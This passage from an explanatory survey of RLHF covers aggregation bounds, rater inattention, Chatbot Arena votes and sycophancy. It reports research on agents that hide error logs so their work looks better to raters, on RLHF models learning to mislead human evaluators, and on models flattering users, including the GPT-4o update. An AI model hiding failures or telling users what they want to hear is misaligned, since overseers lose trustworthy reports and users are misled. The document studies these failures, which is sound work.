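The loss occurs because the logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves a rater's probability of choosing the preferred option only four times as far from 50%. If β is small, the curve is nearly straight over the whole range of utilities and the bound is close to 1. The worst case is raters who always choose the option they prefer, since their votes don't depend on how strongly they prefer it.

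If each user gives several comparisons, a method could look for users who chose response *a* every time. Gölz and colleagues show that the same lower bound still applies to RLHF, because RLHF belongs to a wide class of methods that avoid responses that lose to all the others.

### The bounds for RLHF

Without a KL penalty, RLHF always chooses the response with the highest score, which is the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion is then at most the square of the lower bound, and this square grows like β². For large β, the distortion is also at least about β, roughly twice the lower bound.

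| β | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lower bound for any method | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The square appears because the Borda count compares each response with a typical response instead of with the best one. The proof therefore has to account for the curve's shape twice, once between the winner and the typical response and once between the typical response and the best. At β = 5, the formulas place RLHF's true worst case between 3.5 and 6.4.

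A limit on KL divergence can make things much worse. Suppose β = 5 and nearly every comparison includes response c, an expert's full solution that the starting policy almost never produces. Response a is a partial solution, and response b is a joke that few people enjoy.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to 97% of raters | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility to the other 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
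| Share of votes against c | 3.2% | 3.6% | |

The majority prefers a to b, but both lose to c so heavily that this preference adds only about 1 percentage point to a's vote. The 3% who love the joke, b, add 1.5 points to its vote, so b gets the higher score. Since the KL limit keeps the policy away from c, RLHF moves probability from a to b, and users get less than a sixth of the average utility that a would give them. The loss grows exponentially with β, and at β = 10 the same construction can reduce average utility by a factor of more than 600.

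If the two responses in a pair are not selected independently of each other, the distortion has no upper bound at any β. Gölz and colleagues consider this a concern for Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that fits Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes and gives new and highly ranked models extra comparisons.

In a later, more favorable analysis, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses raters compare and those the starting policy produces. They study a version of RLHF that clips rewards, and in a representative case its distortion grows like β times the logarithm of the mismatch. If a response is 1,000 times as common in the comparisons as in the starting policy's output, that logarithm is 6.9. With no mismatch, RLHF matches the best possible distortion up to a constant factor.

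InstructGPT's raters mostly compared responses from its starting policy, so the mismatch between those responses and the ones the policy produced during training was probably small. The mismatch could be large for a developer who trains on a public dataset of other models' responses.

### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) does not use scores. Developers train a network that takes two responses and predicts what share of raters prefer the first. They then set up a game in which two policies respond to the same prompt, and the first policy's payoff is its predicted share of the votes minus the other's. Both policies must stay within the same KL limit. The goal of training, typically done through self-play, is a policy that no opponent within that limit beats on average, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game.

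If one response beats every other in a majority vote, and the KL limit allows it, the resulting policy always produces that response. If three responses form a symmetrical cycle, like rock, paper and scissors, the policy produces each one a third of the time. Without a KL limit, this method is a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which the economist Peter Fishburn studied in 1984.

Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF attains the lower bound exactly, with or without a KL limit and however developers choose the pairs. The proof starts from the symmetry of the game, which ensures that the equilibrium policy gets an average of at least 50% of the votes against every permitted opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility.

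The next step turns votes into utilities. For any rater and any two responses x and y,

P(x over y) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) · u(x) − (σ(β) − 1/2) · u(y).

Here β/4 is the slope of the vote curve where it is steepest, at a gap of 0, and σ(β) − 1/2 is its average slope between a gap of 0 and a gap of 1. Let x come from the NLHF policy and y from the best policy, and average over raters and responses. The left side is then at least 0, so

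best average utility / NLHF's average utility ≤ (β/4) / (σ(β) − 1/2).

The right side is the lower bound in another form. At β = 5 it is 1.25/0.493, or about 2.5. If 1% of the time raters pick a response worth 0 over one worth 1, β is about 4.6 and the guarantee is 2.34, which Gölz and colleagues call quite reasonable for a worst case.

In the example with the joke, NLHF compares a and b directly. About 71% of raters choose a, so the policy moves towards a.

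NLHF doesn't always give users more utility than RLHF. In the earlier example, 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. NLHF always produces A, since a majority prefers A to each of the others. RLHF gives B the highest reward, and B has higher average utility than A if each rater's utilities are evenly spaced. NLHF's guarantee limits how badly it can do on the worst-case population, but doesn't determine which method does better on an ordinary one.

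### Actual ratings, and guarantees for groups

Worst-case bounds are set by populations constructed to be difficult. Measuring what happens on ordinary data requires people's utilities as well as their votes. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used data from a public tasting in which 3,369 people rated the same four coffees. They treated the ratings as approximate utilities, generated one comparison per person for training, and measured the result using ratings from people outside the training set.

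The simulated raters always chose the coffee they had rated higher, with ties broken at random. This corresponds to an infinite β, where the worst-case bound gives no guarantee. Yet NLHF had a distortion of only 1.28 for the group it served worst. The figure is low partly because both the policy and the benchmark had to stay close to serving the four coffees equally often. Serving them exactly equally often had a worst-group distortion of 1.12.

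NLHF did worse than no training at all for the group it served worst. It raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups.

Brodkey and colleagues propose a method that learns a policy for each of several groups, such as age groups and coffee experts. The groups can overlap, so someone in three of them gets a weighted mixture of the three policies, and each comparison they make updates all three. With enough data, every group gets the same guarantee that NLHF gives the whole population, measured against the best single policy for that group. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite response and the KL limit allows it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

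On the coffee data, the new method had a worst-group distortion of 1.08. In a second test, a language model playing different personas rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", and the worst-group distortion was 1.07 for the new method and 1.36 for NLHF. The researchers did not compare the new method with RLHF, and they chose the coffee groups by judgment after seeing some of the data. The method also requires data on which groups each user belongs to, both in training and in use. If group membership is unrelated to what people want, the old lower bound applies again.

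### Is average utility the right target?

Distortion measures every method against average utility, but maximizing that average is only one possible aim. An and Du describe the training loss as one way of combining people's judgments, with no uniquely correct reward to discover.

The best-known argument for the average is a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) applies to RLHF. The theorem assumes that individuals and society both rank gambles by expected utility, that society treats people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society must rank outcomes by the sum of individual utilities, which for a fixed population gives the same order as the average.

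The assumption that society maximises expected utility is disputable. If two people have an equal claim to one prize, many people would think it fairer to toss a coin than to hand the prize to one of them. A society that maximises expected utility cannot prefer the coin toss, since it is equally good for either person to get the prize.

Averaging also requires a common scale for different people's utilities, and comparisons don't provide one. An average of utilities estimated from choices would give extra weight to raters who read carefully, because their choices look the same as those of raters who care more.

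Majority rule avoids this problem because it ignores how strongly people feel, but it works badly for people who are often outvoted. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues against aggregation in general with an example in which 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats. A policy that follows the majority never gives the 40% what they want. Someone who is also in the minority on formality and technical detail gets a model that doesn't suit them on any of the three.

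One way to protect such people is to give each view a share of the output. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) warns that the KL penalty can lead to "preference collapse", where the policy almost ignores minority preferences. It proposes a different penalty that makes the policy produce each response as often as the reward model predicts people would choose it. In the example, 60% of answers would be direct and 40% would have caveats.

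The policy has no information about which group a user belongs to, however, so it would often give users in both groups the style they don't prefer. Users would get their preferred style 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, compared with 60% if all answers were direct. The minority would gain substantially, but the majority would lose more in total. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much extra weight the minority should have.

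Another option is to maximise the utility of the worst-off group. This protects a neglected group most strongly, but it can require a large sacrifice from everyone else for a small gain to a few people. The result also depends on how the population is divided, since a finer division can reveal a group that is even worse off.

Gârbacea would rather have models learn each user's preferences, with safety limits that apply to everyone. Personalised reward models could resolve many of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues found, because one person can get short answers while another gets long ones. They help less with disagreements about what a model should refuse. If a user asks for help with harming someone, the person at risk may be neither the user nor a rater, so no way of combining the raters' utilities is sure to account for that person's interests.

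## Raters who overlook what matters

Suppose all raters want the same thing and would agree on the better response if they studied both carefully. Their choices can still produce a misleading reward, because raters have limited time and some flaws are much easier to see than others.

### A difference that raters don't notice

Xing models such raters by extending the Bradley–Terry formula. For any pair of responses,

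log odds = η + β · Δ.

Δ is the true difference in value, meaning the difference a rater would find after considering everything relevant. β is the choice precision. Xing calls it the attention multiplier and lets it vary from pair to pair. The default term η is a bias towards one response regardless of Δ, such as a habit of picking the response shown first or the one in a familiar format. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which η is always 0 and β is constant.

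The idea comes from rational inattention, a theory in economics about people who weigh the benefit of a good choice against the cost of gathering information. The rater decides how closely to look by maximising

expected payoff − κ · (information gathered),

where κ is the cost of information. The best strategy gives log odds equal to a default plus the payoff difference divided by κ, so β = 1/κ. If a flaw is costly to find, β is low for that pair. Strictly, the result describes the rater's choices once the facts of a particular pair are fixed. Xing uses the same formula for overall vote shares as a simplification that the theory motivates but does not prove.

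An even split of votes can now mean several things.

| What the raters face | Δ | β | η | Log odds | Share choosing the better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally good answers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| A wrong dosage that nobody notices | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| A wrong dosage that some notice, in the more confident answer | 4 | 0.25 | −1 | 0 | 50% |

A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these votes gives both responses the same score in every row, so training does not steer the policy away from the wrong dosage. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, and recommends being especially suspicious of near-even splits on pairs that matter for safety.

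In a perception experiment, 25 people made 31,854 choices between two rotated bars, picking the one closer to a target angle, so the researchers knew the true difference each time. Xing reanalysed the data and found that β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 between participants. With a difference of one step, the least precise person would choose correctly about 61% of the time and the most precise about 94%.

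Participants were more likely to choose the bar they looked at longer, as if it were the default. When a person looked at one bar for a second longer than the other, the log odds of choosing it were 0.91 higher, nearly as much as a full step of true difference would add. This doesn't prove that gaze changed their choices, because people may also look longer at something they are about to choose. Judging angles is also a much simpler task than judging two long answers.

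### Correct majorities, wrong ranking

Inattention does little harm if β is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, because it only rescales the fitted scores. A low β then has the same effect on the policy as a high KL weight λ, so developers can compensate by lowering λ.

Uneven attention is worse, because it usually breaks the loop condition. Xing gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. B and C might be two versions of the same program, with an obvious bug in C, while A uses a different method that takes effort to follow. Raters easily see the difference between B and C but struggle to compare either with A. Let ε be a small positive number.

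| Pair | True difference | β | Log odds | Share choosing the better response if ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | 60% |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 60% |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 88% |

In every pair, most raters choose the better response. But the log odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε. The Bradley–Terry model requires this sum to be 0, so no set of scores can match the votes.

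When log odds are small, the logistic curve is almost a straight line, and fitting the Bradley–Terry model amounts to least squares. Set C's score to 0 and write x and y for the scores of A and B. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the fit minimises

(x − y − ε)² + (x − ε)² + (y − 5ε)².

At the minimum, the slopes with respect to x and y are both zero, which gives

2x − y = 2ε and 2y − x = 4ε.

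The solution is x = 8ε/3 and y = 10ε/3, so B ranks above A. The fit has to give B a high score to match B's large win over C. If A scored even higher, the model would predict that A beats C by a wide margin, which did not happen in the votes.

The same thing happens when ε isn't tiny. At ε = 0.4, the exact fit gives A a score of 0.98 and B a score of 1.11. This agrees with the Borda theorem, since A wins 60% of the votes in each of its two comparisons, while B wins 40% and 88%, an average of 64%. With λ = 0.1 and a starting policy that produces A and B equally often, the best policy produces B about 3.4 times as often as A. Earlier examples of this kind needed raters with different values, but here all the raters agree that A is best.

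For small log odds, B overtakes A when B's log odds over C exceed A's log odds over C plus twice A's log odds over B. If β is the same for both comparisons with A, it has to be more than four times as high for B against C. It seems plausible that raters' attention is this uneven when one flaw is a visible bug and another takes ten minutes to find, but nobody has measured how β varies between pairs in RLHF data.

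Collecting more votes with the same mix of pairs would not help, since the calculation already assumes exact vote shares, but changing the mix could. For small ε, A moves ahead if raters compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs.

Methods that follow majorities do better here. The Copeland rule and Nash learning from human feedback both choose A, because most raters choose A over each of the others. But these methods fail when a default reverses a majority. If B's confident tone creates a default that lowers A's log odds over B by 2ε, most raters choose B, and so do both methods.

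A developer could also let the preference model represent cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proposes a model with a cyclic part alongside the Bradley–Terry score. Such a model could reproduce all three votes in the example. But with equal data on each pair, its score would still rank B above A, so a policy trained on the score alone would make the same mistake.

### A test on Chatbot Arena votes

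Xing looked for broken loops in users' votes on Chatbot Arena. This test compares models instead of single responses, so the same pair comes up often enough to estimate the share of votes each model gets.

The dataset has 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the votes, then kept only model pairs with at least 100 remaining votes and the largest connected group of models. That left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 decisive votes.

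The test splits the pairs' log odds into a part that a set of scores can match and a remainder that forms cycles. The cyclic share is the remainder's sum of squares divided by that of the full log odds, with each pair weighted by its number of votes. It is 0% when scores match the log odds exactly and 31% in the example with A, B and C.

Chance alone produces some cyclic share, because each vote share comes from a limited number of votes. To find out how much, Xing fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the real votes and used them to simulate 2,000 datasets of the same size. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in these simulations and stayed below 3.5% in 95% of them. In the real votes it was 4.2% (p = 0.008). A standard likelihood-ratio test gave nearly the same result.

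This is good evidence that no single set of scores generated the votes, but the misfit is small. The best scores fit the votes worse than a model that matches every pair exactly, by 0.0034 bits per vote, and Xing estimates that only about 0.0013 bits of this is more than noise. (The result of a fair coin toss carries 1 bit.) No single loop of three models stood out, given how many there were to check. There is therefore little reason to think that the leaderboard ranks models in the wrong order. The small misfit is weaker evidence about reward models, which score individual responses, because averaging over many prompts could hide large differences in attention between one pair of responses and the next.

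The result also depends on how one treats ties. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, the p-value rose to 0.06, and when pairs with few decisive votes were also included, the result was no longer significant. Xing attributes this to dilution by many uninformative votes. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) gives some support for leaving ties out, because it finds that a query's difficulty and subjectivity predict a tie better than the closeness of the two models' ratings does. A tie is therefore poor evidence that two models are equally good, which is what half a win for each implies.

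Even if the loops are real, inattention may not be the cause. Xing points out that the data combine votes from many users and prompts, and combining them can produce loops by itself. The platform also chose which models to pair, and the test treats that choice as fixed. The test rejects a single score for these votes but doesn't show why it fails.

### When raters see only part of what happened

Even a careful rater can't notice something that isn't on the screen. AI agents now carry out long tasks with software tools, and the user may see only a short log or a final report.

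Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what RLHF does in this situation. In their model, the rater sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and works out the average value of each course of events under that belief. The rater then chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with these averages as the utilities. When what the rater sees depends only on what happened, the reward model learns how good each course of events looks to the rater. These choices satisfy the loop condition exactly, so the test that Xing ran on Arena votes would not detect the problem.

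In one example, an agent has installed graphics drivers, which is worth 1, and can then install CUDA, a toolkit that needs those drivers. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages, but failure then subtracts 6 instead of 5 because the user dislikes hidden failures. The rater sees only the log. If CUDA fails and the agent has hidden the error, the log shows only the driver installation, exactly as it would if the agent had stopped there.

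Suppose the installation works half the time, and a rater who sees only the drivers in the log thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth −5 in total, so the rater values the bare log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. The rater can see that an openly logged failure is worth −4. Hiding a failure therefore makes it look better (−2 instead of −4), although it is really worse (−5).

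The table gives average values for this case and for a second case, where the installation works only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a bare log hides a failure.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True value, first case | Apparent value, first case | True value, second case | Apparent value, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
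| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

RLHF favors the policy with the highest apparent value. In the first case, the agent hides errors, though logging them would be better. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the agent's policy looks better than the truly best policy and raters overestimate it by more. The average overestimate here is 1.5, compared with 0 for the truly best policy.

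In the second case the agent should stop, but stopping looks suspicious. It instead attempts an installation that will probably fail, with full logging, which shows the rater that it is hiding nothing. This is *overjustification*, in which the agent's policy is worse than the best policy but raters underestimate its value by less. The average underestimate falls from 5.4 under the best policy to 0 under the agent's, while the true value falls from 1 to −2.5.

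Lang and colleagues prove that when RLHF prefers a worse policy to the best one, at least one of these two failures must occur. The proof starts from the identity

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

If a policy has a lower true value than the best policy but a higher apparent value, its overestimate must be larger or its underestimate smaller. The theorem assumes that the rater always sees the same thing when the same thing happens.

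Lang and colleagues borrow a definition of deception that requires only the systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. An agent that had only learned that adding a certain instruction leads to higher scores would meet this definition, even if it had no plan to deceive anyone.

Raters can't always solve the problem by being more suspicious. In the first case, hiding errors no longer benefits the agent once the rater's suspicion exceeds 5/6, or about 83%. In the second, no level of suspicion leads to the right policy. The agent tries the installation either way, hiding errors when suspicion is below 83% and logging them when it is above. Lang and colleagues show that this is true whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one-third.

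Lang and colleagues agree that the problem disappears if the rater knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly. If the agent always attempted the installation and hid its errors, a rater who knew this would value a bare log at −5, because it would always mean a hidden failure. The agent would then no longer benefit from hiding errors. But Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic. To learn the agent's habits, raters would first have to discover some of the failures missing from the log.

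Developers could instead build the rater's beliefs into the reward model. In four simulated cases, including the two above, standard RLHF never found the best policy. A version given the rater's exact beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. In the first case, its policy still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so the rater's choices don't determine what each kind of success is worth. Real raters' beliefs are also much harder to specify. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), a theoretical follow-up, acknowledges that developers cannot realistically model them precisely.

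These examples are tiny simulated worlds, but a similar effect appeared in an experiment with people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people typically three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. RLHF made the answers more convincing without making the model better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a question-answering test and by 18.3% on a programming test.

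### What better evaluation aids would have to do

Developers can give raters tools such as a search engine, a program that runs code, or an AI assistant that points out flaws. Xing argues that these tools help to the extent that they raise β on the comparisons that matter, and that collecting more votes of the same kind is a poor substitute.

When β is low, the number of votes needed to tell which response is better grows as 1/β², so halving β quadruples it. If β is 0, no number of votes is enough. Suppose a wrong dosage in one response raises the other's share of the vote only from 50% to 51%. Xing's bound implies that any method would then need at least about 2,000 independent votes to identify the better response with an error rate of 5%. If a tool raised that share to 90%, a majority of three raters would be right 97% of the time.

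But the aid has to help raters with the right pairs. In the example with A, B and C, doubling a small β on all three pairs doubles every score and leaves B first. A tool that flags obvious bugs would mainly help raters compare B with C, which would widen B's lead. The tool would put A first only if it more than doubled β for A against B, or more than tripled it for A against C. Developers can't identify these pairs from the votes alone, because a flaw that nobody notices produces the same even split as two equally good responses.

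An aid can also give raters a new default. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested ten forms of AI assistance at Google DeepMind. Raters judged whether individual sentences from an AI model's answers were accurate, while an AI fact-checker searched the web for evidence. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3%.

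Raters who saw the AI fact-checker's verdict, explanation and confidence relied on it too much. Those who saw only its search results and selected quotations did better when it was right and no worse when it was wrong. In Xing's formula, a verdict may mostly change η, since it pushes raters towards the AI's answer whether or not that answer is right, while evidence may raise β. Accuracy was 91.3% when the AI rated the sentences it was confident about and raters with evidence judged the rest, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

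As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of assistance that suggested an answer made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers would have to keep adapting the assistance. They tested raters on single sentences with a definite answer, so the results may not carry over to comparisons of long responses.

When information is missing, the aid has to supply it. If the log in the CUDA example recorded every hidden failure, each policy's apparent value would equal its true value, and RLHF would choose correctly in both cases. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, where they train a monitor to read everything the agent did and report signs of deception. Without such a monitor, a human rater given the full record of a long task would still have to search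 it for the relevant line.

Developers could test whether an aid helps by taking two identical responses, putting a known error in one, and comparing raters' votes with and without the aid. The true difference Δ is the same both times, so if there is no default, the ratio of the log odds is the factor by which the aid raised β. If the share of votes for the response without the error rose from 51% to 90%, β would have risen about 55-fold. The test covers only flaws that developers know how to plant, so an aid that finds those may still miss flaws that a policy develops during training.

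## How rater biases become model behaviour

Raters can overlook flaws, and they can also give weight to things that should not count, such as whether a response agrees with the user. After RLHF, language models often show *sycophancy*, the tendency to endorse what a user believes or has done even when it is wrong. A slight preference for agreement in the raters' comparisons can be enough to produce it, because fitting the reward model turns that preference into a reward gap, which policy training then magnifies.

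### From a lean in the votes to a habit

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds that they think it does, which is false. One response agrees and another corrects the mistake. If the two are otherwise alike and 60% of raters prefer the one that agrees, the reward model scores it 0.405 higher. The best policy under a KL penalty with weight λ then multiplies the starting odds of agreeing by e^(0.405/λ).

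| Share of votes for agreeing | Reward gap | Policy agrees, from 50% at λ = 1 | From 50% at λ = 0.1 | From 10% at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.12 | 53% | 77% | 27% |
| 60% | 0.405 | 60% | 98% | 86% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 70% | 99.98% | 99.8% |

At λ = 0.1, a 60% preference for agreement raises how often the policy agrees from 10% to 86%.

But responses usually differ in more than agreement. If raters check the fact, and being right adds 1 to a response's score, the correction leads by 0.595. Training at λ = 0.1 then cuts agreement from 50% to about 0.3%. The bias is still in the reward, but accuracy outweighs it. The bias does the most damage when raters overlook the error, because accuracy then adds little to the correction's score.

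Length bias is an older concern and works the same way. If every extra 100 words adds 0.1 to the score regardless of content, then at λ = 0.1, being 300 words longer than an equally good rival multiplies a response's odds by about 20. Developers can count words and adjust for length, but agreement is harder to measure because it depends on the user's beliefs as well as the response.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and traced part of it to raters' votes. With truthfulness and other qualities held constant, raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs. This finding left open how much of the sycophancy came from the votes and how much from later stages of training.

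### When training makes a model agree more

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the conditions under which policy training increases agreement with false beliefs. Take a prompt that contains such a belief, and let A be 1 for a response that endorses it and 0 for any other. For the best policy under a KL penalty,

new share agreeing − starting share agreeing = Cov(A, e^(r/λ)) / Z.

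The covariance is taken over the starting policy's responses. It is positive when responses that agree tend to have higher values of e^(r/λ), the weight that training puts on each response. Z is the average weight. If m₁ is the average weight of agreeing responses and m₀ is that of the others, the formula implies that training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. In the muscle example at λ = 0.1, this ratio is about 58.

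Shapira and colleagues note that the change in the share is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the starting share. They conclude that a policy confident in its own knowledge is effectively safe, but this depends on how confident it is. With a ratio of 58, a policy that starts by agreeing 1% of the time ends up agreeing 37% of the time.

When λ is large, e^(r/λ) is close to 1 + r/λ, and the change becomes approximately

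p(1 − p) · (mean score of agreeing responses − mean score of the others) / λ.

Under gentle training, then, agreement rises exactly when agreeing responses have the higher mean score. This condition is much easier to check, but it can mislead when training is strong. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 10% of corrections are unusually clear and tactful and score 2, and the rest score 0. The means are 1 for agreement and 0.2 for correction. From a starting rate of 50%, the policy at λ = 1 agrees 62% of the time, as the means suggest. But when λ is below about 0.46, training lowers agreement instead, and at λ = 0.1 the policy agrees less than 0.1% of the time because it has learned to write the tactful correction. A few very high-scoring flattering responses could have the opposite effect, making strong training raise agreement even when corrections have the higher mean.

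Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for developers who leave the policy unchanged and keep the highest-scoring of several sampled responses. In that case, each response is weighted by a power of its score percentile instead of by e^(r/λ).

### From votes to the reward gap

The gap in mean scores comes from mixed pairs, in which one response agrees and the other does not. Shapira and colleagues define the raters' bias as the average log odds of choosing the agreeing response in these pairs. If the votes fit the Bradley–Terry model, this average equals the gap in mean scores.

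The bias toward agreement is an average of log odds, so it can be negative even when agreement wins most votes. Suppose 90% of the agreeing responses are mild and beat any correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% endorse something dangerous and win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all mixed pairs, yet the average log odds are −0.09 because the few lopsided losses outweigh the many narrow wins.

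In this example, training reduces agreement only if λ is above about 10. At λ = 0.1, agreement rises from 50% to 98%, because the policy drops the dangerous responses and keeps the mildly agreeable ones. A developer who checked only the mean scores would have expected sycophancy to fall.

If the votes don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the bias and the gap can have opposite signs. Shapira and colleagues construct four responses for which the average log odds favor agreement by 0.32 while the fitted means favor correction by 0.07. They also prove that the signs match when the bias is large compared with the model's average error in predicting votes on mixed pairs. For example, if that error is 2 percentage points and every vote share lies between 10% and 90%, a bias above 0.22 guarantees that the signs match.

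Balancing the topics in the data doesn't remove raters' bias toward answers that agree with the user. If one user thinks a policy is a disaster and another thinks it is a triumph, raters with this bias will reward a different answer for each. The reward model can then learn to score agreement highly, even if both opinions appear equally often in the data.

### Measurements on public reward models

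To see how often real reward models favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' dataset. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, the team generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. They scored all the responses with three public reward models trained on human comparisons, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

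The agreeing responses had a higher mean score than the correcting ones on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer.

Agreement may not fully explain the result. The two instructions also affect tone, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model might score the supportive responses higher for their encouraging style. They did not control for length either. A few of the questions, such as one asking for the model's favorite color, have no factual answer.

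The team then sampled responses from a different model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As they sampled more responses, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others. The theory predicts this, but any other result would be surprising, since the same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the responses. The result does show that the pattern carries over to another model's ordinary responses.

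They also compared an existing public model before and after PPO training, and the trained version was more sycophantic. This comparison addresses the question more directly, but it covers only one pair of models, and the reward used in that training may not have resembled the ones the team measured. The result is also a little puzzling, because if rewards favor correction on most prompts, sycophancy should fall overall unless it rises steeply on the rest.

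### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty c from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief, where

c = λ · log(m₁/m₀),

or zero if that is negative. In the muscle example the penalty is 0.1 × log 58, or 0.405, which cancels the raters' lean. Of all the policies that agree no more often than the starting policy, this one is the closest in KL divergence to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. The penalty therefore disturbs the rest of training as little as possible. It doesn't make the model less sycophantic than it was at the start, so a policy that already agreed with half of all false beliefs would go on doing so.

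Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts, so the team also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. They did not test either version. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who measured agreement from a model's internal activity, subtracted it from the reward, and got less sycophantic responses when they kept the best of several samples.

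It is hard to know when to apply the penalty, because users often imply beliefs without stating them, and a response can endorse a belief by omission. A policy trained against an imperfect detector will learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Developers also need to know which beliefs are false, because penalizing all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

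The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favor more agreeable responses. Simon Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's first statement, in which it admitted relying too much on short-term feedback.

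This account is plausible given how rewards add up. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 0.3 higher than agreement, and the thumbs signal scores agreement 0.5 higher. If the thumbs signal counts for 20% of the total, the correction leads by 0.14. Raising that share to 50% puts agreement ahead by 0.1, without any change in the raters or in either signal. At λ = 0.1, a policy that began by agreeing half the time would then agree 73% of the time.

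Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the model because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. Testing which model users like has the same bias as a reward built from what users like, so the user test was unlikely to reveal the problem.

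OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it has not published the size of the effect or an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. The episode is therefore good evidence that user feedback can favor agreement, but weaker evidence that this was the main cause. It also differs from the Bradley–Terry case because users rate a single response with a thumbs up or down instead of comparing two.

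### How often models affirm users, and why users like it

Sycophancy is easiest to measure when it produces factual errors. In *Science* in March 2026, Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford studied a broader kind, in which models endorse what users have done. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, the 11 models they tested, including GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, affirmed users' actions on average 49% more often than people did.

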